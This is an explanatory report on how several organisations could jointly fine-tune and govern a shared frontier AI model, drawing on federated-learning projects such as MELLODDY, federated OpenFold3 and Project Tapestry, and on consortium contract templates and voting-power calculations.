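# Governing the shared fine-tuning of a frontier AI model by several organisations

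## What does it mean for several organisations to fine-tune one model?

In joint fine-tuning, several organisations further train one AI model and share the result. Each contributes data, computing power or changes it has already trained. The organisations must agree on who may alter the model, who checks the changes and who answers for the consequences, which a company developing a model alone would decide internally. They also need a way to tell whether everyone has kept to the agreement. Most of the experience they can draw on comes from models well below the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

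### What training changes

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A model has billions of them, as Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, and training adjusts them until the model handles language, code or images well. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets customers send requests to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file and cannot recall it.

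Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, an account of joint training projects centred on US national laboratories, put one copy of a model with 70 billion weights at about 130 gigabytes. (They give the precision as 32 bits per weight, but the figure fits 16 bits; at 32 bits the file would be twice as large.)

A training program shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, periodically saving a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers use checkpoints to resume an interrupted run, to compare versions, and to return to an earlier version when a later one turns out badly (a rollback).

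Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, called the base model, on further material. That material may be plain text from a specialised field, pairs of questions and good answers, or scores that a person or a program gives to the model's attempts.

An update is the difference that such training makes: the weights afterwards minus the weights before. Imagine a model with only three weights.

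| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.53 | −1.20 | 0.74 |
| Update | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Anyone who holds the old checkpoint can add the update to it and obtain the fine-tuned model exactly. But adding the same update to a different checkpoint, say (0.40, −1.00, 0.90), gives (0.43, −1.00, 0.84), a model that nobody has trained or tested.

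A full update has as many numbers as the model itself. An adapter is much smaller, because the trainer leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. One common kind, the low-rank adapter, applies to the model's large tables of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. Instead of changing each one, the trainer learns two thin tables, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is the same size as the large table. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent of the original. An organisation can keep an adapter as a separate file, or multiply the thin tables and add the product to the base weights, which turns the adapter into an ordinary update. Kotevska and colleagues expect that exchanging full sets of weights will become impractical for models with a trillion weights, and that joint projects of that size will need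 adapters or updates that cover only some of the weights.

### A consortium of four

Suppose four organisations, A, B, C and D, form a consortium to fine-tune one model. The members supply 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the computing power, respectively. A also supplies the base model and acts as steward, which means it holds the official copy and merges approved updates into it.

The percentages measure only how much computing hardware each member provides. D, with the smallest share, may own the data that the others most want. B, C and D together provide 60 per cent of the computing power, yet they cannot alter the official copy unless A carries out the change. The members negotiate how to turn these unequal contributions into votes, duties and ownership, and the result depends partly on how they divide the training work.

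### Pooled data

In the simplest division of work, A does all the training. B, C and D choose the data they are willing to contribute, check that they have the right to share it, and send it to A. They may also lend A computing time. A combines the data, fine-tunes the model, tests it, and gives the others either the new weights or access to the finished model.

Raw data crosses the organisational boundary here, and A can read all of it. B does not see C's data unless A passes it on. B also cannot easily tell from the finished model alone whether A used B's data for the agreed purpose, or used it at all.

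The Nemotron Coalition comes close to this pattern. NVIDIA launched it in March with eight AI companies as members (NVIDIA, 2026). Mistral AI and NVIDIA plan to develop a base model together on NVIDIA's cloud, and the members will contribute data, evaluations and expertise to its later training. NVIDIA promises an open frontier model, but its announcement does not describe any right for members to approve or refuse changes.

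### Local training and merged updates

Federated learning moves model weights between participants and leaves the data in place. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) gives the example of face recognition on phones, in which a server sends weights to millions of phones, each phone trains on its owner's face, and the server merges the updates the phones return. One round among the four members would run as follows.

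1. A sends the current checkpoint to B, C and D.
2. Each member, A included, trains that checkpoint on its own data and its own machines.
3. B, C and D subtract the weights they received from the weights they now have, and send the resulting updates to A.
4. A merges these updates with its own, for example by averaging them, and the new checkpoint opens the next round.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, which plans a frontier-scale effort for summer 2027 or later, uses the term "consortium training" for a form of federated learning with a few large sites. Tapestry (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary federated learning more by its participants and their rights than by its algorithm. The participants are national laboratories or research institutes, dozens at most, and they have a say in the rules, unlike phone owners in ordinary federated learning. Each site trains the entire model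 for hundreds or thousands of steps before it sends anything. Because the exchanges are so infrequent, they can travel over the public internet, whereas exchanging corrections after every step would require the fast links inside a data centre.

Each member sends out its updates and receives the merged weights back. Without extra protection, A sees every member's update separately. B, C and D see only the merged model, but each receives all of it and can keep a copy. A technique called secure aggregation can let A compute the combined update without seeing the individual ones, though A then has less to inspect if something goes wrong.

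An organisation can reveal information about its data even if it never shares the data itself. Kotevska and colleagues warn that updates, performance figures and model outputs can all leak sensitive information, and they cite attacks that recover training data from shared updates. Tapestry considers its infrequent updates safer than step-by-step corrections, because many steps of training dilute the trace of any one example. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is unconfirmed for frontier models because, according to Kotevska and colleagues, measurements of leakage from shared weights have not been validated at that scale.

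Their own evidence calls for similar caution about size. They describe two laboratory deployments as "frontier-scale", which is accurate for the supercomputers involved, but the reported tests used versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, with between 1 and 70 billion weights.

### Separate modules

The members can also train different parts of the model separately and join them at the end. They first agree on a base model and the form each module must take. B, C and D then each train a module on their own data, alongside an unchanged copy of the base model. A assembles the modules and adds a router, which selects the modules that should process a given input. FlexOlmo is a research model built this way.

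Companies already commonly use models that run only some of their parts for each request. Apple has an on-device model with 20 billion weights, in which a small component selects 1 to 4 billion for each request. Apple trained those parts itself, whereas in a modular consortium separate organisations would train them without ever seeing one another's data.

B sends A a finished module, usually once, instead of an update in every round. A can examine and run the module, and so can anyone who later receives the combined weights. Like other trained weights, the module may contain traces of its training data. It remains identifiable as B's contribution, and A can leave it out of a later version, but the members would then have to test the remaining combination again.

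A related design splits the model so that no participant holds all of it. In Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026), each participant keeps one stage of the model, and the participants' machines pass intermediate results from stage to stage. About 330 machines, most with consumer graphics processors, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights this way in 40 days. They trained it from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing model, and it was far smaller than a frontier model. Unlike a module, a stage is of little use by itself, so a participant who leaves does not take a working model.

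Real projects can mix these methods. Under Tapestry's plan, partners can contribute some data to a central collection for training the base model, while keeping sensitive data at their own sites and sending only weights. Each member can also train alone, so joint training has to offer an advantage over that. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) tests this on financial and medical tasks by comparing models fine-tuned on pooled data, models fine-tuned through federated training, and models that five simulated institutions each fine-tune on only their own share of the data.

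### Private copies from one provider

Many organisations already fine-tune the same commercial model without governing it together. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made Nova Forge generally available on 2 December 2025 to let customers build on Amazon's Nova models, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025).

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes the procedure. A customer picks a Nova checkpoint from an early, middle or late stage of training, then trains it on Amazon's machines with a mix of the customer's own data and data that Amazon has prepared. The mixing is partly meant to prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses older abilities as it learns new material. The customer may add reinforcement learning, with software in the customer's own environment scoring the model's attempts. Finally, the customer imports the result into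 Amazon's hosting service as a private model.

The product page, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, lists Reddit and Sony among the users. Reddit's changes do not reach Sony's model, and neither company's changes reach the Nova model from which both started. AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* does not mention Nova Forge, but it states as a general policy that AWS does not train an underlying Amazon model on the data that customers use to make private versions of it.

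Each relationship is therefore between one provider and one customer, however many customers there are. If Reddit trains its copy badly, only Reddit's copy gets worse. In the consortium of four, a bad update from B also ends up in the model that A, C and D use, so each of them has a reason to want a say before A merges it.

### Why software review does not carry over

Software teams have long had procedures that let many people change one program. A programmer proposes a change, a tool shows the lines that differ, a colleague reads them, automatic tests run, and someone with authority accepts the result. Suppose a bank requires a second signature on payments above 1,000, and a programmer raises that threshold to 10,000. The reviewer sees one changed line and knows what it will do.

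A tool can compare two checkpoints just as precisely. In the three-weight example, it would show that one weight rose by 0.03 and another fell by 0.06. But nobody can tell from these numbers whether the model now drafts better contracts or has started to reveal passwords. A model's behaviour arises from billions of weights acting together, and most weights have no meaning that a reviewer could check one at a time. The reviewer has to run the changed model and observe what it does, which tests only the situations someone thought to try.

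Other habits from software development also fail. Version-control tools flag a conflict when two programmers edit the same line, but full updates from B and C will usually change many of the same weights, so the steward learns very little from an overlap. A can always average the updates, whether or not the resulting model works. Undoing an old change is also harder. If A subtracts B's update six months later, it does not get the model that would have existed without B, because C and D have since trained on checkpoints that contained B's work.

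Much of the procedure around the weights still applies. Members can review the training code line by line, give every checkpoint a fixed identity, and require named people to approve a merge. For code that runs at several sites, Kotevska and colleagues favour a scheme in which publishers and reviewers sign each application and each site decides whose signatures to trust. Members could sign a file of weights in the same way. The signature would show which file the reviewers had approved, but their confidence in how the model behaves would still depend on the tests they had run.

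### Is any closed frontier model governed this way?

A brief check of news coverage and known partnerships in October 2026 found no closed frontier model that independent organisations fine-tune jointly with shared rights of approval. Companies need not announce such an arrangement, so one may exist unreported.

The nearest closed case found is Apple's work with Google. In a joint statement of 12 January, Google (2026) said that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and Apple later described its new family of five as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The collaboration seems looser than those words suggest. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that it trained four of the models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini. This is distillation, in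 which one model learns from another's answers. Neither company's statement mentions a shared right to approve changes.

Three US nuclear-security laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, come closer to joint training. Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories tested a federated system on public documents, then used it to train models on proprietary data spread across all three sites. They do not give the size of the models trained on proprietary data. All three laboratories belong to one federal agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which can settle disputes that A, B, C and D would have to settle by contract.

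## What have joint training projects done so far?

Competing drug makers have trained models together at least twice, although they have no common parent agency to settle their disputes. Open communities have built language models in public, and Project Tapestry ran its first joint experiments in 2026.

None of these projects produced a model that counts as frontier-scale today. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, was among the larger models of 2022. The drug companies' models are specialised and much smaller, and Tapestry calls its runs proofs of concept.

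### Five drug companies tune a protein model

AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a publicly available model that predicts the joint structure of a protein and a small molecule. Each company owned several thousand laboratory-determined structures that it would not show to the others. The project took less than ten weeks from preparation to finished model. This account comes from *A new operational standard for industrial federation* by Apheris, the company that supplied the connecting software.

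Much of that time went into making the companies' data comparable. Each had prepared its structures under its own conventions, so their specialists agreed on a common format, quality thresholds, and criteria for including a structure. They also agreed how to split the data into training and test sets without showing it to one another, presumably to keep one company's test structures out of another's training set. Because nobody could inspect all the data in one place, each company ran the checks on its own machines, and the specialists settled discrepancies through discussion and by running evaluations at every site.

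Each company's own security and IT staff vetted and approved the software, installed a gateway within the company's network, and allowed only outbound connections. A company could enter a training cycle once it had secured computing time, tested its installation and completed its security approvals. If it was late, it had to wait for the next cycle. Apheris does not explain who judged whether a company was ready, or what would have happened if a company had disputed that judgement.

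The training used 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, 16 for each company, for close to a month. In every round, each site adjusted its copy of the model ten times, using eight batches of examples for each adjustment. It then sent an update of about 2 gigabytes to a coordinating server, which merged the five updates.

Even updates of that size, far smaller than a large language model's, strained the connection. Apheris puts the network limit at "10 mb/s", which probably means megabytes, because it also describes updates arriving every few minutes. Sending 2 gigabytes takes a little over three minutes at 10 megabytes per second, but about 27 minutes at 10 megabits per second.

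The companies chose synchronous training, in which no round can finish until every site has sent its update. They wanted everyone to contribute equally and feared that faster sites would otherwise pull the model towards their own data. The slowest site therefore sets the pace, and training stops if any site cannot run. In Apheris' example, four companies finish a round in two minutes and the fifth needs 24 seconds more. The other four spend 40 minutes waiting over 100 rounds, and more than three hours over 500.

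In early runs, the available bandwidth varied considerably between companies. The partners had already agreed who would handle such problems and whom to call next, so engineers from the drug companies, Amazon Web Services and Apheris worked on the bottleneck together, and the project stayed on schedule. Before the main run, Apheris had found a fault in a package used by NVIDIA FLARE, the open-source framework on which its product is built. The fault caused the coordinating server to leak memory in every round until its operating system shut the process down. Apheris contributed a fix to the public project.

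According to Apheris, the finished model predicted the contact area between protein and molecule better than the public OpenFold3 and any single-company model in the comparison, and worked on a broader range of inputs. Apheris gives no figures for these gains and quotes none of the five companies. It sells the software, so its claims about the result deserve less confidence than its account of the logistics, which includes several setbacks. Each company could check the claims by testing the model against its own on private benchmarks.

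The records are harder to assess. Engineers monitored every site during training. Apheris mentions "governance for releasing checkpoints" among the project's outputs but does not explain the rules, and it does not describe a way for one company to examine or refuse another's update. It says only that the server combined updates "in a privacy-preserving manner". If that method hid the individual updates, nobody could have inspected one before it entered the model.

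### Ten drug companies and a ledger

An earlier project, MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery), wrote more of its rules into the training software. It ran from 2019 to 2022 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Ten drug companies took part, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis. Universities and technology firms, including NVIDIA and the French company Owkin, helped build the platform.

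The companies trained a network to predict how a small molecule will behave in laboratory tests, for instance whether it blocks a particular protein. The network had a shared trunk and a private head for each company. The trunk turns a molecule's structure into an internal description, which each head uses to predict the results of its company's own tests. The companies trained only the trunk jointly, so each could keep its list of tests private. That list might reveal something about the diseases the company was working on.

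*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2023) describes the platform. After each training iteration, the platform combined the companies' corrections under cryptographic protection. The partners' different roles were set out as rights and permissions on the platform, which they administered in a decentralised way so that no single partner controlled them all. Owkin's Substra software added the ledger mentioned in the project's name, a shared record of the operations that the partners ran. Such a ledger can help a company establish which program used its data, but the companies had to test the resulting weights to find out whether they were any good.

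In *MELLODDY* (2024), Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues report that joint training improved each of the ten companies' own models overall. They tested it on an unusually large collection of more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements, covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 laboratory tests. Gains were markedly larger for tests of drug safety and of how the body takes up and clears a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less.

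Researchers from the drug companies helped write that paper, which makes it better evidence than a vendor's article, though they were still judging their own project. It supports a narrower conclusion than "joint training works", because the ten companies shared a trunk and each kept a head fitted to its own purposes. The members of a language-model consortium would have to agree on how one finished model should answer the same request, which these companies never had to do.

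### Tapestry's plans for reviewing updates

Project Tapestry aims to build a common language model, and it has published more about its intended controls than about any training run. About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026 to plan it. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes an "N+1" design, with one shared base model and a derivative for each of the N members.

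Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, called the principle behind this "anti-capture". He wants the architecture to prevent things from being "yanked from you because somebody changed their business model", since contracts and policies depend on trust. In the consortium of four, if A changed its strategy and stopped sharing new versions, B would still have its own derivative and could keep training it. But without rules for merging, B would have no say over the next version of the shared model.

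Dean Wampler, who co-leads the architecture work, discussed several such rules in Paris:

- Certain people would have review rights over incoming updates, as the maintainers of an open-source program do over changes to its code.
- The project would keep a versioned history of contributions, so that members could see which updates went into which checkpoint.
- The steward could roll back one member's update without discarding everybody else's.

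AI Alliance lists these as topics of his talk and does not claim that anyone had built them. Reversing a single update would also take more than subtracting it once other members have trained on top of it.

Another speaker, Hector Liu of the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, argued that developers must be able to trace checkpoints and behaviour back to the data behind them, in case a government later asks to audit or remove the influence of a certain body of text. Tapestry already asks anyone offering data to state its origin, owner, licence, privacy status, jurisdiction and permitted uses. Liu's proposal would also require a record of what each site did with the data.

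The project has divided the remaining questions among work groups that AI Alliance calls provisional. According to AI Alliance's *Work Groups*, the governance group is responsible for decision rights and crediting contributions, and the evaluation group for audit evidence and release conditions. The charter of another group, AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group*, includes two of the hardest questions: who decides how often members send in their weights, and how much each contribution should count without letting anyone take control of the project.

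At the launch in April, AI Alliance promised a board above the work groups, with representatives from "major contributing organizations". It is unclear whether "major" would include a member like D, which has little hardware but valuable data. The roadmap lists a "formation steering committee" among the steps completed by 1 September, and an initial governance structure and legal entity among those still under way.

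By contrast, the project's rules for code are already in use. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which others can read and discuss before anyone accepts them. They must also sign off every change under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a standard declaration that they have the right to contribute it. Code, documents and data have separate open licences. AI Alliance's *Tapestry Repo Guide* points contributors to a folder of governance designs and tells them to treat these as constraints on the software from the start. It lists a single implemented component for training, a prototype that runs on a "tiny demo model".

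AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes two merge rules in the prototype. A quality floor rejects updates that score too low, and a cap limits any one participant's influence. Suppose the four-member consortium weighted updates by computing power and set the cap at 30 per cent. A's weight would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. If the others shared the difference in proportion to their computing power, B would have about 29 per cent, C 23 and D 18. A small program can easily enforce these rules, but the members would still have to agree on the cap and on the test that defines quality. A member who controlled that test could keep out updates it disliked. AI Alliance does not claim that the prototype provides "production governance".

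### What Tapestry's first runs found

The project completed its first technical milestone on 1 September 2026, with two proofs of concept run across four sites. AI Alliance lists these as BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. In one, BharatGen, a government-backed Indian model project, trained jointly with Monash. The other apparently linked Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged weights but kept their training data local.

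Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse, though the project's summary does not specify the measure. For example, two sites that each train for 1,000 steps would halve their merges from ten to five by merging every 200 steps instead of every 100.

This finding complicates Tapestry's plan, which relies on rare exchanges to limit network load and protect the data. If more frequent merging gives a much better model, members must weigh quality against network load and perhaps privacy, and whoever decides how often to merge also decides whose interests come first. Two small experiments are not enough to establish the right balance for a frontier model.

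Uneven hardware limited how much one site learned from the other. The Indian site had more graphics processors and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first, and by then it had merged only a couple of its partner's updates. In a larger consortium, a member with slow machines could have full voting rights and still have very little effect on the model.

The five drug companies had avoided this by making every site wait for the others. Tapestry's sites waited for one another only up to a set limit. When one dropped off the network, the other kept training with the latest update it had, whereas a synchronous run would have halted. The drug companies chose equal influence over the ability to continue when a partner fails, and Tapestry chose the reverse.

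The project also tried to adapt models to particular cultures. Further training on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. AI Alliance reported this under the heading "What didn't work". In its press release a month later, AI Alliance (2026) announced that teams "demonstrated cultural alignment" for India and Vietnam, but did not mention the difference between survey answers and behaviour. A partner who read only the release could easily think the problem was solved.

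An experiment in the project's code repository, possibly the source of this finding, shows how hard such changes are to measure. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, the contributor jneums (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion weights. One copy was trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as religion, law and family, and another on a similar amount of Arabic text about neutral subjects such as weather and sport. jneums then gave both copies a ten-question survey based on the World Values Survey, which places countries on a map of cultural values. Comparing the copies separates the effect of cultural content from the effect of training on more Arabic.

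The contributor set the pass marks in advance. Across four samples of articles, the culturally trained copy ended up 0.051 closer to Egypt's position than the neutral copy did, about three times the variation between samples. But it moved only 0.039 from the original model, short of the required 0.05, so the experiment failed. These shifts are small, given that an early version of the map put Egypt and Sweden about 2.1 units apart. On a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, the advantage over neutral text disappeared.

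Some earlier runs had seemed to pass, but they used a single sample of articles, and the apparent success disappeared when jneums drew new ones. A consortium that approved an update on one good test result could be misled in the same way. The experiment involved one contributor and at most two consumer graphics processors, so it offers no evidence about joint training. However, it followed a useful practice by making the pass mark public before the result and keeping the failure on record.

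The next phase, planned for September to November 2026, was to connect more than two sites, set a merge schedule for unequal hardware, and turn version 0.1 of the data rules into a framework that partners can sign. The newest entries in the AI Alliance's *Blogs*, which run to 5 November, include no results from this phase. Wampler warned in June that it would be difficult to merge across uneven hardware and to stop a shared model from memorising a member's private data. The September findings leave the second problem unsolved.

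### Language models built in the open

Open communities have mostly avoided merging separately trained updates. They divide the work around the training, and one organisation or team runs it.

The best-known example is BigScience, a project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of researchers from many institutions built the language model BLOOM. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes training data in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Working groups prepared the data, the model's design and its evaluation. The project then trained the model for about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors in a single French public supercomputer, Jean Zay.

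The engineers kept a public diary of the run, including its crashes and restarts, so outsiders could follow technical decisions almost as they happened. The project released the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Its participants thus shared the decisions made before training and the rules for using the model afterwards. The project had only one training run, so they had no competing updates to approve during it.

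InstructLab, which IBM and Red Hat opened to the public in 2024, came closer to ongoing joint fine-tuning. Contributors who wanted the model to learn a skill or body of knowledge submitted a few example questions and answers as a pull request. Maintainers reviewed the request and could ask for changes. Once they accepted it, a larger "teacher" model produced many more examples in the same style, and the project used these to tune the shared model. Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024) described the underlying method in *LAB* and applied it to models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

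This procedure avoids much of the difficulty of reviewing weights. A maintainer can read ten questions about tax law and spot a wrong answer, and the public repository records who proposed the material and who accepted it. But the maintainer sees the examples before the teacher model generates more from them and before any training takes place, so a contribution that looks sensible can still have unwanted effects on the model's behaviour. Contributors must also be willing to publish their material, so the five drug companies could not have used this procedure for their protein structures.

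For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers of 14 open language models, from grassroots groups and research institutes to start-ups and large technology companies. Collaboration covered datasets, benchmarks, software and computing time as well as the models themselves. The projects took five forms of organisation, ranging from control by a single company to grassroots work under a non-profit sponsor. Knowing that a project is "open" therefore gives a prospective member little idea of who makes the decisions. The study relies on developers' accounts of their own projects and does not test which form of organisation produces safer or better models.

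NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition seems likely to be near the company-led end of that range. Its announcement does not cover approval rights, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the members will make decisions jointly or contribute to a model that NVIDIA and Mistral AI control.

### Controls in use and controls on paper

| Control | Where it appears | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Security and readiness checks before a company joins | Federated OpenFold3 | Used in a month-long run |
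| Each member tests the merged model on private benchmarks | Federated OpenFold3 | Available to all five companies; no scores in Apheris' account |
| Permissions by role, with a ledger of operations | MELLODDY | Used by ten companies |
| Public diary of the training run | BigScience | Used for one central run |
| Review of proposed training material | InstructLab | Used on small language models |
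| Time limit on waiting for another site | Tapestry | Used in proofs of concept |
| Quality floor and cap on one member's influence | Tapestry | Prototype with a tiny model |
| Review rights over updates, versioned contributions, rollback of one update | Tapestry | Discussed as design |
| Board of major contributors | Tapestry | Announced |

The controls with a track record mostly apply before or around training. They cover who may connect, what software may run, which examples go in, and how to handle a slow or absent partner. Drug companies have used them under commercial pressure. They don't depend on the size of the model, although larger updates would make the logistics harder.

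There is much less evidence about controls over a member's trained update. Tapestry's prototype can automatically reject a weak update, but only on a toy model. None of the published accounts describes a member examining a rival's update and refusing it, or a steward removing one after the merge. The drug companies may have had little need for either, since each could test the result privately and ignore it if it was poor. Members that all depend on the same official copy could not ignore a poor result, so they would need to agree beforehand on who can reject an update.

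## What must the members agree before training starts?

The members need a consortium agreement, a contract that sets out who can reject an update, what the model is for, who owns it and how a member can leave. Most projects under Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, must have such a contract, and many start from a template called DESCA. *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), a notice from the Bavarian research-funding adviser BayFOR, describes the template as the de facto standard.

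DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (version 2.0, 2024) includes the drafters' comments beside the clauses. Version 2.1 followed in March 2026, but none of the changes BayFOR lists concerns voting, ownership or exit. The drafters wrote for research projects in general, not for frontier models, so only some of the clauses suit shared weights.

### What the model is for

DESCA's purpose clause is short because each project's grant agreement with its funder already describes the work. Four companies funding their own project have no grant agreement, so they need to name the base model, the uses they want and the uses they forbid.

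Agreeing on forbidden uses matters more for a language model than for a new battery, because a member could use the same weights to answer customers' questions or to write malware. The ban also has to cover models derived from the shared one, or a member could get around it by making its own version.

### Who should be steward?

A's role is closest to that of the coordinator in DESCA, who chairs meetings, checks that partners meet their obligations and passes on the funder's money. Unlike the coordinator, who does not hold everyone's results, A holds the shared model, so the agreement has to state what A owes the other members, such as a copy of each new checkpoint by a fixed date, and how they can replace A.

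Under DESCA, partners list their "background", meaning the knowledge and technology they bring to the project. Unlisted items carry no right of access, so the drafters urge all partners to check what the others have left off the list. A partner needs the assembly's approval to withdraw a listed item. If A lists its base model and its strategy changes halfway through the project, it cannot withdraw the model without that approval.

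A need not be the steward. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, observe that whoever runs the central server controls how and when updates enter the model, and so can affect its accuracy and bias. They propose that participants first decide whether they compete or collaborate over data, then whether training runs through a central server or directly between participants, and finally whether one party or all of them will own the model. The answers help identify a suitable type of organisation.

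| Type | How it works | Where it fits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Independent organisations share decisions and ownership | Collaborators, often in research | Three healthcare projects |
| In-house | One company runs the training and owns the model | A company guarding its position against competitors | Google's Gboard phone keyboard |
| Joint venture | Members set up a new organisation that trains or coordinates | Partners that want to sell the model | Expected by the researchers |
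| Third party | A body with no stake in the result runs the training | Competitors with a common problem, such as banks fighting fraud | Expected by the researchers |
| Decentralised autonomous organisation | Software rules, usually on a blockchain, coordinate the members | Experimental | Expected by the researchers |

The researchers developed this scheme by consulting 15 experts from health, finance and energy at a conference workshop in Budapest in September 2024 and in follow-up conversations. They then applied it to four systems already in use. They acknowledge that their method limits how far their conclusions generalise. None of the four systems trains a frontier language model.

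The evidence linking competition to in-house training is especially weak. It comes from Gboard, where Google trains on its own users' phones, so it doesn't show how competitors could train together. The drug companies in MELLODDY shared control of their platform even though they competed. A neutral third party looks more useful to rivals than in-house training because it has no product of its own to favour. However, A may refuse to hand its base model to an outsider, and Barbereau and colleagues note that the party that starts a collaboration usually controls how the others take part.

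### Which decisions need a vote?

DESCA reserves several matters for a general assembly of all partners, including admitting or releasing a partner, proposing a new coordinator and declaring a partner in breach. A consortium fine-tuning a shared model would add the choice of base model, the list of forbidden uses, the rule for merging updates and any release of weights to outsiders. Changing the text of the contract generally requires every partner's signature.

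The assembly is too slow to approve each merge. Even an extraordinary meeting needs seven days' notice, and its decisions bind only once the partners have accepted the minutes, which can take another 25 days. Members that merge weekly need to delegate routine decisions to the steward or a smaller committee, and have the assembly set limits on what that delegate can decide.

Under DESCA, each partner has one vote. A meeting needs two-thirds of the partners, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast. In a consortium of four, three partners must attend. If all four vote, a proposal needs three votes, but if only three attend, two are enough, so half the consortium could bind the rest. The drafters noticed that this lets a minority decide, and for decisions made without a meeting they require 51 per cent of all partners, which here means three.

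Requiring three of the four members to agree, regardless of who attends, closes the gap. Any three members can then make a decision, and any two can block one.

That rule needs an exception for misconduct. DESCA lets a partner accused of a breach vote on the accusation, but not veto the result. In a group of four, the accused and one ally could prevent a finding of breach. If the accused is A, which holds the official copy, the others would have no remedy inside the consortium. The members could avoid this by counting only the votes of the three who are not accused.

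### What is a vote worth?

A might object to having the same vote as D when it supplies 40 per cent of the computing power. If the members instead weight votes by computing power, at 40, 25, 20 and 15, and require more than half to pass a decision, D still has as much power as B despite having fewer votes.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. It is based on the number of groups of members that have enough votes to win with that member but not without it.

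| Winning group | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, D | 55 | A, D |
| A, B, C | 85 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A |
| A, C, D | 75 | A |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

In the group of A, B and C, for example, A is decisive because B and C have only 45 votes without it, but B is not, because A and C would still have 60. A is decisive six times and the others twice each, which makes 12 in total. A's index is therefore 6 ÷ 12, or 50 per cent, and B, C and D each have about 17 per cent. B has ten more votes than D but no more power, because either can win with A alone and, without A, they can win only if B, C and D all vote together.

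Small changes to the rule can shift power in ways that the vote shares conceal.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, three of four needed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Votes of 40, 25, 20 and 15, more than half needed | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Votes of 40, 25, 20 and 15, two-thirds needed | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Votes of 30, 29, 23 and 18, more than half needed | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

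Combining DESCA's two-thirds threshold with weighted votes would give A a veto, because the other three have only 60 votes between them. A's index would still fall, because A would need two partners to pass anything instead of one.

The last row uses the weights that resulted from capping A's influence on merging at 30 per cent. If the members also used these weights for voting, D's share would rise from 15 to 18 per cent but its power would drop to zero, because any two of A, B and C could win without D, and D could not win with only one of them.

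The index treats every grouping of members as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely than others. If B always sides with A, the two control the consortium under either simple-majority rule. The index also leaves out the power A has outside the vote as steward.

### Who owns the weights?

Under DESCA, results belong to the partner that produces them. Partners own a result jointly only when their contributions cannot be separated for legal protection, a situation the drafters associate mainly with patents.

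That exception becomes the normal case when weights are merged, because nobody can pick out B's part of the resulting checkpoint. Separate modules fit the template better because they stay identifiable.

DESCA has two options for joint owners:

- Each owner may use the result freely for non-commercial research and teaching. It may also exploit the result commercially or license it to outsiders, provided that it gives the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation.
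- Each owner may exploit or license the result as it sees fit, without asking or paying anyone.

Neither option lets the other members refuse. Under the first, D could license the shared model to a company that A, B and C consider dangerous, as long as it warned and paid them. That may be tolerable for a patented valve, but an outsider with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the file on. The members should require a vote before anyone gives the weights to a third party.

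The drafters recommend a separate, detailed ownership agreement for anything commercially valuable. A jointly owned company could hold the shared checkpoints and license them to the members on equal terms, while each member owns its derivative, subject to the list of forbidden uses. The law is unsettled on whether copyright covers weights, so the contract may be the members' main protection.

### Costs, secrets and audits

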